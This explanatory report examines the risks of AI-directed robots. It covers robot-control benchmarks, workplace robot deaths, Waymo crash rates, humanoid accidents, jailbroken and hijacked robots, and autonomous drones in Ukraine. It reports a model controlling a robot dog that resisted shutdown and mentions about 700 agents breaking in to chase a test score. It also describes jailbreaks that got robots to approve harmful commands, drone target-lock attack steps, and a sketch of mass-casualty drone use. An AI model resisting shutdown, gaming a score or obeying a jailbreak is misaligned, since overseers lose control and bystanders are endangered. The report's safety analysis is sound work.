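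Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a different skill, programming a robot. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no robotics expertise worked in two teams to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same jobs to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the four jobs that both teams had finished, such as connecting to the dog's camera, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

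The people were beginners, so the comparison makes Claude look better than it should. Claude also failed to fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball but could not control the push, whereas people steering the dog manually could nudge the ball home after some practice. A researcher typed the first prompt and approved Claude's commands throughout. Since 2025, however, an unfamiliar robot is no longer much of an obstacle to a model instructed to use it.

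Leet and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on real hardware. They tested nine models on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. Each model had 20 trials per task, with at most 40 actions per trial. With partial credit, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%. Complete success was rare. In 180 trials of standing two bottles upright, the models stood one bottle up six times and never both. The study had no human baseline, and GPT-6 Astra graded the recordings, including those of its own trials.

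The models usually identified the right next step and how to recover when an action failed. They mostly failed because they ran out of actions or did something irreversible, such as squeezing a pen cap so that it shot out of reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts to pick something up. Astra and other stronger models did so in 32–39% of attempts.

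Results elsewhere range from near-complete success to complete failure, depending on the task and on what the model has to work with. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 controls a robot arm by writing code. The system succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials, compared with 49 and 30 for two specialised robot models. Only Claude's system could recover from robot errors, but it still succeeded 94 times without that help. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), Opus 5.5 and two other leading models completed none of 25 realistic tasks in simulation.

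Astra's success rate also varied widely by task. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), it succeeded 76% of the time on a set of two-armed tasks but only 19% on a benchmark that required it to work out the position of each finger. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), Astra and Claude Fable 5 had low success rates at folding a cloth and closing a lid, even after seeing demonstrations.

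*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between how often models recover from their own failures on a benchmark and how well they do on it. Persistence is therefore useful in a robot. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also named for this trait. If a persistent robot is trying to get scissors from a drawer, it may find the drawer stuck or locked by a parent, and it needs some way to tell that it should give up if the drawer is locked.

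### Robots that disobey

Some robots directed by a general-purpose model have already done dangerous or disobedient things. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) covers 33 real trials with Astra, only one of which was fully successful. Leet and colleagues say the experimenters stopped the trials because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe actions, which damaged the hardware. This looks like poor control of the robot arm, since breaking it did not help complete the task.

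In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated an earlier, software-only version of the test and attributed the resistance to unclear instructions rather than a wish to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task, and the resistance stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. This explanation also fits Russell's robot, which disables its off switch only so that it can fetch the coffee. It doesn't fully explain the robot dog's behavior, though, because some resistance remained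 there after explicit instructions.

None of this research describes a robot outside an experiment whose model pursued a goal or harmful subgoal that nobody had given it. The closest thing to a public example is a humanoid that collapsed and thrashed at a Beijing robot conference in 2026 until staff pinned it down. Mala Bhargava, a columnist for Mint, cites it in an article about rogue AI agents with bodies, but the robot was malfunctioning after losing its remote connection. The lack of real cases is only mildly reassuring, because few robots directed by such models work outside laboratories yet.

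### Whether a subgoal counts as thinking freely

The claim that robots cannot think freely depends on what counts as a goal. It is trivially false if subgoals count, since Astra chose to check its grip on the bowl. The claim holds if only final goals count, because in nearly all of these cases the model was pursuing something that people had asked for. The main exception is the agents that gave up their own runs for the group.

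But the narrower meaning weakens the other half of the argument, that only a machine that thinks freely could threaten humankind. The Hugging Face agents did serious, coordinated damage in pursuit of a test score. The absence of free thought is reassuring only if harmful subgoals stay small, and a break-in by about 700 agents is evidence against that. Cotra, one of the investigators, said that in her own view the incident was a "major warning shot".

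A better argument for the original view is that a robot's body limits what a model can do. An agent on a server can make thousands of attempts in a day, and developers can run hundreds of copies of it. Argon completed only about seven small steps an hour with its robot arms. Leet and colleagues' software also restricted how far an arm could move in one action, whatever command the model sent. A model with the same bad subgoal could therefore do much less with these arms than with a network connection.

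Many planning models can act over a computer network as well as through a robot. Google's can search the web, and Claude programmed its robot dog from a laptop. A planning model with an unintended subgoal could pursue it over the network, where it is far more competent, without using the robot's arms. Some subgoals would also require no dexterity from the robot. A humanoid could keep a three-year-old out of the living room by standing against the door.

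## Accidents and hijacked robots

The first known robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979. An arm that fetched parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for half an hour. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes this death as background to an official count of later ones. Nearly all of those later deaths involved machines that had no AI model planning their actions.

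### Deaths and injuries in factories

Layne works at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. He searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each case to check that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years of records. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots, and in 32 a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim.

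At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A jammed robot can look switched off when it is only waiting for a signal that the way is clear, and removing the obstruction may send that signal. In one case, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to pull debris out of it.

Very basic task autonomy, without any self-direction, was enough for these robots to kill people, because they moved without checking whether anyone was in the way.

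Counts like this depend on the definition of a robot. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne's figure is easier to trust because he explains how he confirmed the cases. But even 61 deaths in 24 years is fewer than three a year, while Manufacturing Dive reports 5,070 fatal work injuries of all kinds in the United States in 2024.

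Deaths also grew much more slowly than the number of robots. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose about eightfold. This suggests that each robot became less dangerous, although he didn't have the US robot counts needed to calculate a proper rate.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, including one for a death and six for permanent total disability. In 85% of cases, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have contributed.

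Some "robot-related" claims don't involve a robot hitting anyone. About a fifth of the Ohio claims came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and in 202 claims the robot had no power at the time. Reviewers classed the robot as autonomous or automatic in only 34 claims, though they couldn't tell in another 227. In one of the 34, an employee reached under a driverless vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel ran over his hand.

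The kind of severe injury a robot causes depends on whether it can move around. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77 accidents from the severe injury reports of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

South Korea's figures look much worse. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports 355 casualties from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths.

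| Record | What it counts | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2017 (Layne) | Deaths at work with confirmed robot involvement | 41 | 41 |
| United States, 2015–2022 (Sanders and colleagues) | Accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | Not given |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) | Workers' compensation claims, including minor ones | 1,076 | 1 |
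| South Korea, 2011–2020 (The Asia Business Daily) | Casualties in national industrial accident statistics | 355 | 29 |

One in twelve of the Korean casualties died, compared with about one in a thousand of the Ohio claimants. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in which injuries each system counts, since Ohio workers can file claims for injuries as minor as a bruise.

The Korean death in the headline is a rare case in which a robot's perception seems to have been at fault. The robot apparently mistook a man for a box, lifted him with its gripper and crushed him. Only a robot with task autonomy could make that mistake, because an arm that repeats fixed movements doesn't identify boxes. But nothing in the account suggests that the robot was doing anything except moving boxes, and better perception would have made it safer.

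### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxis are a good test of whether more task autonomy means more injuries, since they drive themselves through traffic all day. So far, more autonomy seems to mean fewer injuries, at least compared with human drivers.

Waymo publishes figures for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

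The rate of 0.01 corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the rate could be low by chance, but the true rate is probably no higher than about 0.03, roughly a seventh of the human rate.

These are Waymo's own figures, and some of its choices affect the result. For example, people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

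Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion using a broader measure that includes crashes without injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the crashes that people would typically report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rates for 2021–2024 were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026).

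Waymo has been putting more cars on the road in Los Angeles County, so a rising crash count there doesn't by itself show that its cars are becoming more dangerous. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in the county in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. In 82 of this year's crashes, the Waymo was standing still.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet that has driven 271 million miles would have been involved in only a few even if it drove no better than people do. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Waymo's human benchmarks also leave out freeways, so the results provide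 little evidence about high-speed driving.

### Humanoids in public

Nobody publishes comparable rates for humanoids. The evidence is mostly videos of mishaps at shows, which give some idea of how humanoids hurt people but can't show how often it happens per hour of use.

A video that spread in June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 in a blue clown wig kicking a small boy in the stomach at a martial-arts show in Xinjiang, China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick. According to enikos.gr's *Βίντεο*, the robot staggered back a few steps, then continued its routine. The boy was not seriously hurt.

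Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". This sounds like a poor excuse, but it is probably accurate. People had programmed the moves beforehand, and the robot's own contribution was to keep its balance. It didn't choose to kick the boy, and it apparently couldn't choose not to. Too little autonomy was the problem here, since a robot that noticed the boy could have stopped. (The organisers could also have put up a fence.)

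Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. This seems low for a kick, since a 10-kilogram object presses on the floor with that much force when lying still. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) gives the torque of the robot's joints as over 100 newton-metres. That would produce a steady push of about 170 newtons at the end of a 60-centimetre leg, and the momentum of a swinging leg would add to the force.

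An accident in February 2026 involved more autonomy. Ta Nea reports that another G1 lost its balance in front of an audience and hit a man in the face, making him bleed. In a post that Ta Nea reproduces, a user named Eren Chen blames the robot's training, which he says rewarded it for getting back up by any means. He says it kicked someone in the nose while trying to stand.

If Chen is right, a learned controller chose the movement that injured the man. That is still task autonomy, because people had decided that the robot should get up after a fall. As with the household robot that holds the living-room door shut, the controller's training left out something people cared about. But the controller could injure the man by moving its legs without taking account of his face, even if it didn't predict that a kick would help.

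Lim also describes a G1 that injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi in March 2026. As in the June accident, the robot seems to have been performing a fixed routine with a person too close to it. At a Chinese robot sports event, another robot left its track and ran into a spectator. Its steering evidently failed, but Lim doesn't say whether software or a person was controlling it.

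The G1 is a fairly small humanoid, at about 32 kilograms, and larger ones could do more damage. Ta Nea mentions a lawsuit in which a former Figure engineer alleges that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. This is an allegation, not a test result, but a full-size humanoid can be dangerous without punching anyone.

### Why a falling humanoid is dangerous

A robot that falls over releases energy

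*E* = *mgh*,

where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. For a 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, this comes to about 550 joules. A 7-kilogram bowling ball would have to fall 8 metres to release as much.

How badly a falling robot injures someone depends on where the energy goes. The floor may absorb most of it, and a glancing blow does less harm than being underneath. If all 550 joules went into a person over a distance of 5 centimetres, the average force would be 11,000 newtons. Over 20 centimetres, it would be 2,750 newtons. Padding therefore reduces the force by lengthening the stopping distance, while a hard metal shoulder could cause serious injury if it landed on someone's head.

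The energy released when a robot falls rises steeply with its size. A half-size copy of the same robot would weigh 8.75 kilograms and its centre of mass would drop 0.4 metres, so its fall would release only about 34 joules. Doubling every dimension multiplies the mass by eight and the drop by two, which makes the energy sixteen times as great. If the two robots bumped into someone at the same speed, the larger one would have eight times the energy, because only the mass would differ.

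Videos of people playing beside small humanoids are therefore little evidence that full-size ones are safe to stand next to. Brooks's advice to keep three metres away applies to full-size ones.

Switching the robot off does not solve the problem either. A table stays up without power because its weight rests inside the area between its legs. A walking humanoid's weight is outside the area of the foot on the ground much of the time, and the robot stays up only by continually moving its other foot into place. If it loses power mid-step, it can't move that foot, so it falls.

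If the joints lock when the power goes, the robot falls like a pole 1.6 metres tall. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in a little over a second, with its top moving at nearly 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A bystander who reacts at once may have time to step aside, but a toddler or someone with a walking frame may not. If the joints go limp instead, the robot collapses closer to where it stood.

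A better emergency stop would make the robot crouch or sit before it loses power. This depends on the motors, battery and balance controller, and a fault in one of those may be why somebody pressed the button. An engineer can add a second controller for emergencies, give the robot wheels and a heavy base, or keep people out of its way. Each of these removes some of the reason for using a humanoid.

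### Jailbroken and hijacked robots

No one meant to cause harm in the accidents above, but researchers have shown that people can deliberately make a robot cause harm, either by using prompts to manipulate the AI model that directs it or by breaking into its software.

In 2024 a group at the University of Pennsylvania reported that it had jailbroken three AI-directed robot systems, including a Unitree robot dog, with a 100% success rate. Several of the same researchers published another paper on the problem in *Science Robotics* in 2026. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the paper cites a case where a jailbroken chatbot agreed to have its robot deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards.

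George Pappas, the paper's senior author, argues that methods that make chatbots safer don't carry over to robots. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, but a robot told to pour hot water has to check whether a mug or somebody's hand is underneath.

A study from Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London tested whether popular AI models could safely run robots in everyday situations, such as helping an older person at home. The tests included harmful tasks based partly on FBI reports of technology-assisted abuse. The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025) reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Several also found it acceptable or feasible for a robot to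 threaten office workers with a kitchen knife.

The study tested which commands the models would approve, not whether a robot could carry them out. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and they may refuse more. But poor dexterity is not much protection against the first command, because knocking a cane out of reach is easier than screwing in a light bulb.

Google tests the safety of the models behind its robots with its own set of tests, called ASIMOV after the science fiction writer who proposed that robots must not injure people. Press reports give two pairs of scores for the version about jailbreaks, 99.5% against 82% and 98.8% against 73.5%. The two pairs cannot both describe the same measurement, so relying on either would be unwise.

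Even at the better scores, between one attack in 200 and about one in 80 succeeded, if the scores are the shares of attacks that the model resisted. An attacker who could keep trying, with the same chance each time, would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 attempts at the lower rate and about 60 at the higher. A robot should therefore limit or report repeated attempts, and something other than the model should be able to stop a dangerous movement.

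Hijackers can control a robot without manipulating its AI model if they take over the software around it. At the security event Geekcon in Shanghai in 2025, researchers took control of a Unitree humanoid, used it to take over a second robot nearby and had a robot knock down a mannequin. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of AI-driven robots, describes attacks that don't require access to the software. For example, false laser signals can stop a vehicle's lidar from detecting an obstacle. The planning model may then order the vehicle to drive ahead, which is reasonable given the sensor data it received.

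In each case a person supplied the harmful purpose, so the robot's lack of its own goals did not make it safe. A robot with better judgement might have been safer because it could have refused to cooperate.

### Safeguards and their gaps

Factories have the best-developed safeguards, partly because they have had the longest time to learn from accidents. Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area while the robot runs, and shutting off and locking out its power before anyone does unusual work inside. The lock keeps a colleague from switching the robot back on. This procedure would probably have prevented many of the maintenance deaths if people had followed it every time.

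A cage can't protect people who have to share a space with a robot. For robots used this way, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists limits on the force, pressure and energy of contact. The maker can meet these limits by slowing the arm, covering it with soft material or stopping the motors when sensors detect contact. Sanders and colleagues recommend sensors that can detect individual hands and feet, which makes sense given how many fingers stationary robots cut off.

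Limits of this kind don't work as well for a humanoid, because gravity supplies the energy of a fall. A 70-kilogram machine moving at 250 millimetres a second, which ISO's draft gives as a reduced speed for robot arms, carries about 2 joules of energy. When it falls over, it releases 250 times as much, however slowly it was walking. ISO is still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until that standard is finished, a company that wants to put walking humanoids among its workers has no agreed test for whether they are safe enough.

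Feng and colleagues argue for checking both the wording of a robot's instructions and its planned actions against physical limits. The Penn researchers likewise want several safeguards, so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. They suggest explicit rules for the model, checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and training data that covers safety.

The checks between instruction and movement seem the most promising of these, because they can work even when somebody has manipulated the model. A simple program can block fast arm movements near a person, whether the order came from an owner, a jailbreak or a mistake. But it relies on sensors to locate the person, so an attack on the sensors could defeat it. It also wouldn't stop the robot from taking away somebody's cane with a slow, gentle movement.

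Andrew Hundt and Rumaisa Azeem, who led the Carnegie Mellon and King's College study, think this is a matter for regulators too. In their paper, they call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Something similar has arguably worked in factories, where claims fell as standards improved. But a factory robot does the same few jobs for years, whereas an overnight update can give a household robot a new model and new ways to fail.

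### The scale of these harms

All the real injuries described here are cases of harm to individuals, the smallest of the three scales. The 77 severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues studied caused 93 injuries, or about 1.2 per accident. An industrial arm can hit only people within its reach, and a humanoid can fall only on people standing next to it. After either accident, someone can usually turn the machine off before it hurts anyone else.

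Hijacking weakens that last protection, because an attacker may keep the robot going and may also use it to hijack another, as happened at Geekcon. But the second robot at Geekcon was nearby, and the target was a mannequin. To cause mass casualties, an attacker would need a great many robots at once or armed robots.

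## Armed robots that select targets without an operator

Armies already use armed robots on a large scale, above all drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Richard Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov has an interest in a high figure because he is calling for an "Army of Robots". His figure also includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

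An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that this definition depends on what a weapon does rather than how it looks. A weapon with no AI might qualify, while a remotely piloted drone may not. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

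### Which parts of an attack are automated

An attack involves navigating, recognising possible targets, choosing one, deciding to strike it and steering into it. Software can now do each of these steps to some extent, but armies have automated some much more than others.

The most detailed account of how this works is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers. *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes her as a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, so she is well informed but not entirely detached.

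Navigation is the least controversial part of a drone's autonomy. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam satellite signals, so a long-range drone finds its position by comparing its camera images with stored satellite and terrain images. Planners may give it a route with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. Ukraine's Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly steers the final approach, sometimes from over 1,250 kilometres away.

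Target-recognition software detects an object in the camera image, classifies it as a tank, truck or person, then tracks it as it moves. According to CSIS, the distance at which this works in combat has risen from 300 metres to about a kilometre, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

The most widely useful function is target lock, which keeps a drone on its target after the radio link fails. In a system made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the object from one image to the next while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps correcting the object's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100.

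People still make most of the decisions. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all systems now in the field keep a human in control "to a significant extent", according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

### One attack with a target lock

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used targeting systems. It fits on a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. An attack on a truck would go like this:

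1. Before launch, a soldier enters a PIN, without which an enemy who captured the drone could not use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies the drone towards the front by live video, while a display shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal.
3. If the jamming gets too strong, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side.
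4. The pilot searches for a target, sees the truck and confirms by eye that it is worth attacking.
5. The pilot activates the lock. This is the decision to strike, and the last decision that a person has to make.
6. The drone steers itself into the truck, which can be moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly.

This is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because a person selected the target. The software then follows the target, which people do badly because video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

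The human decision also comes shortly before the explosion. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from a kilometre away arrives 36 seconds later. Portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the drone may be out of contact for only the last seven to eleven seconds. A soldier could still raise his hands in surrender in that time, and nobody could call the drone off.

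### How often the drones hit

CSIS reports that automated navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. In 2024, a Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor put the hit rate at 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots, and predicted a rate of about 80% with AI. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that the rate for one brigade using his products had risen from 20% to 80%.

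| Source of the figure | Kind of claim | Pilot steers throughout | Software steers the final approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Think tank, based on interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor | Unnamed official's estimate and forecast | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% |
| Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent | Manufacturer's preliminary result from one brigade | 20% | 80% |

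The figures agree well, but they are not three separate measurements, because Azhnyuk was also one of Bondar's interviewees and the official was making a prediction. None of the figures comes with a count of launches and hits, though even the smallest robot-arm experiments usually report how many attempts were made and how many succeeded.

The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told Bondar that highly skilled pilots already hit their targets 30–50% of the time. A 75% hit rate would be roughly double that, but more than seven times the rate of a beginner who hits 10% of the time. So the main effect is to make ordinary soldiers about as good as the best ones, and training on some of these systems takes as little as 30 minutes.

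A "hit" is also fairly loosely defined. Ukrainian operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which generally means it hits the tank but not necessarily its weak spot.

Still, the rates fit the number of drones soldiers say they use. If each drone hits with probability *p*, one hit takes 1/*p* drones on average. CSIS reports that units used to need eight or nine drones per target, which implies a hit rate of 11–13%, and now often need one or two, which implies at least 50%.

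### Weapons that may have chosen for themselves

In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million that Ukraine built that year. The AI mostly helped with navigation, recognition and tracking. Bondar told GZERO Media that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment" (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Since then, evidence of weapons that choose their own targets has accumulated, although much of it is disputed.

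Ground robots provide the least evidence of machines selecting targets without an operator. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. Some of the vehicles carried machine guns. The attack succeeded, but people operated the machines remotely. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* also describes an operation without infantry, which does not mean it had no operators. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that even humanoids have reached the Ukrainian front and that armed robots are supposed to follow.

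The Hornet, a Ukrainian loitering munition (a drone that can circle over an area until it finds a target to crash into), is harder to classify. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards an area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). That would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon. Zhluktenko describes a less autonomous system, in which the operator keeps in touch through a Starlink satellite terminal and the target lock takes over when a steep dive breaks the connection.

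Both men could be right, because some drones have more than one mode. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, soldiers in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say that the Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can recognise a target from a database and lock on to it with or without a pilot. Someone examining such a drone can tell that it is able to attack without a pilot, but not whether it did so on a particular day.

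The oldest disputed case is from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating soldiers there in 2020 and were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had chosen a target or killed someone in that mode.

A Ukrainian claim goes further but has less evidence to support it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them in what he calls "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapons. Kokhanovskyy works in the defence industry and could gain sales from a frightening reputation.

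The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. One computer was unencrypted, so they could read its terrain images and code. They say the code showed what sort of target the drone had learned to recognise.

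On their account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and it picked its own target there, probably propane tanks. The last human decision came before the flight, rather than seconds before the explosion as it would have with a VGI-9.

The lack of an antenna proves little because, as Rzeczpospolita explains, the drone could have been flying a fixed route. The code is much better evidence, but only experts from one side of the war have examined it. The journalists saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, not the one that killed people. Bondar said that if the findings are correct, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type. She called the Nvidia computer the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. That seems right, but it is a smaller claim than saying that this drone chose its target.

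Nothing in the case suggests that the weapon was self-directed. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, described it as a pre-programmed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. It could target a propane tank rather than a wall, although it seems to have hit the wall, but it could not decide against attacking the petrol station.

### Whether such weapons are in wide use

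In September 2025 Perlo and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous military robots were "not yet widely used in combat". This was well supported at the time. Only a small share of drones had AI features, and for most of those a pilot chose the target.

By late 2026 that claim is harder to defend, though probably still true. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Fedorov says Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says AI helps select and recognise targets in practically all the long-range drone strikes on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian units show.

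None of the weapons described here is "fully autonomous" if that means nobody tells the weapon even where to go. If it means that the weapon chooses a target within an area a person has picked, the Hornet may qualify, and Ukraine can launch hundreds of those. The truth of the September 2025 statement therefore depends increasingly on the word "fully". Without that word, the claim that "autonomous weapons are not used in combat" would very likely be wrong today.

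There may also be more cases than have been confirmed. A drone without a data link sends back no video and leaves no operator's log, so unlawful attacks are likely to become harder to prove and easier to deny, according to Small Wars Journal. The Zaporizhzhia case is a partial exception, because drones that fail to explode leave their computers behind as evidence.

### Whether a few people could kill many

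Critics of these weapons worry more that a few people could use them to kill a great many others than that drones will develop intentions. According to Anews, the United Nations human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states ban them. Russell's scenario of a truckload of tiny armed drones is an extreme version of the same worry.

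The argument is that drones that select their own targets would let a few people carry out an attack that would otherwise need hundreds. Suppose a pilot can fly ten attacks a day and hits a person 15% of the time. Hitting 1,000 people in a day would then take about 670 willing pilots. If the drones instead found people by themselves and hit 75% of the time, it would take about 1,330 drones. If each person could set out 100 drones in a day, one person with about a dozen helpers could do this. At an assumed $500 each, the drones would cost under $700,000.

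The workload is invented, and the 75% comes from attacks in which a pilot had already chosen the target. No comparable figure exists for drones that search for human targets on their own. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and manufacturers advertise it. Azhnyuk sees full autonomy as a way to multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100". Much of the software is also easy to obtain, because Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision models and publicly available images.

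Jamming is one of the main reasons that armies are automating their drones. It can disable a piloted drone by cutting its radio link, but drones like those at Zaporizhzhia had no link to jam and could find their way from stored images. Jamming is therefore a weak objection to concerns about such drones, though people who think the danger is exaggerated usually raise it first.

Target recognition is a more serious limit. Decoys, camouflage, fog, rain, darkness and dense cities all make the software less reliable. One of UNN's experts thinks drones will still have operators in the medium term, because an error during a long unsupervised flight could make the drone attack friendly troops or civilians.

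Errors also matter more where there are few real targets. Software might recognise 90% of military vehicles and mistake only 2% of civilian ones for military. On a road where half the vehicles are military, about 2% of the vehicles it picks out would be civilian. On a road where only 5% are military, about 30% would be. The same drone could therefore be accurate enough at the front but not in a town behind it, where fewer vehicles are military.

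But software's poor ability to tell soldiers from civilians restrains only attackers who care whom they hit. Someone who wants to kill as many people in a crowd as possible needs the software only to detect people.

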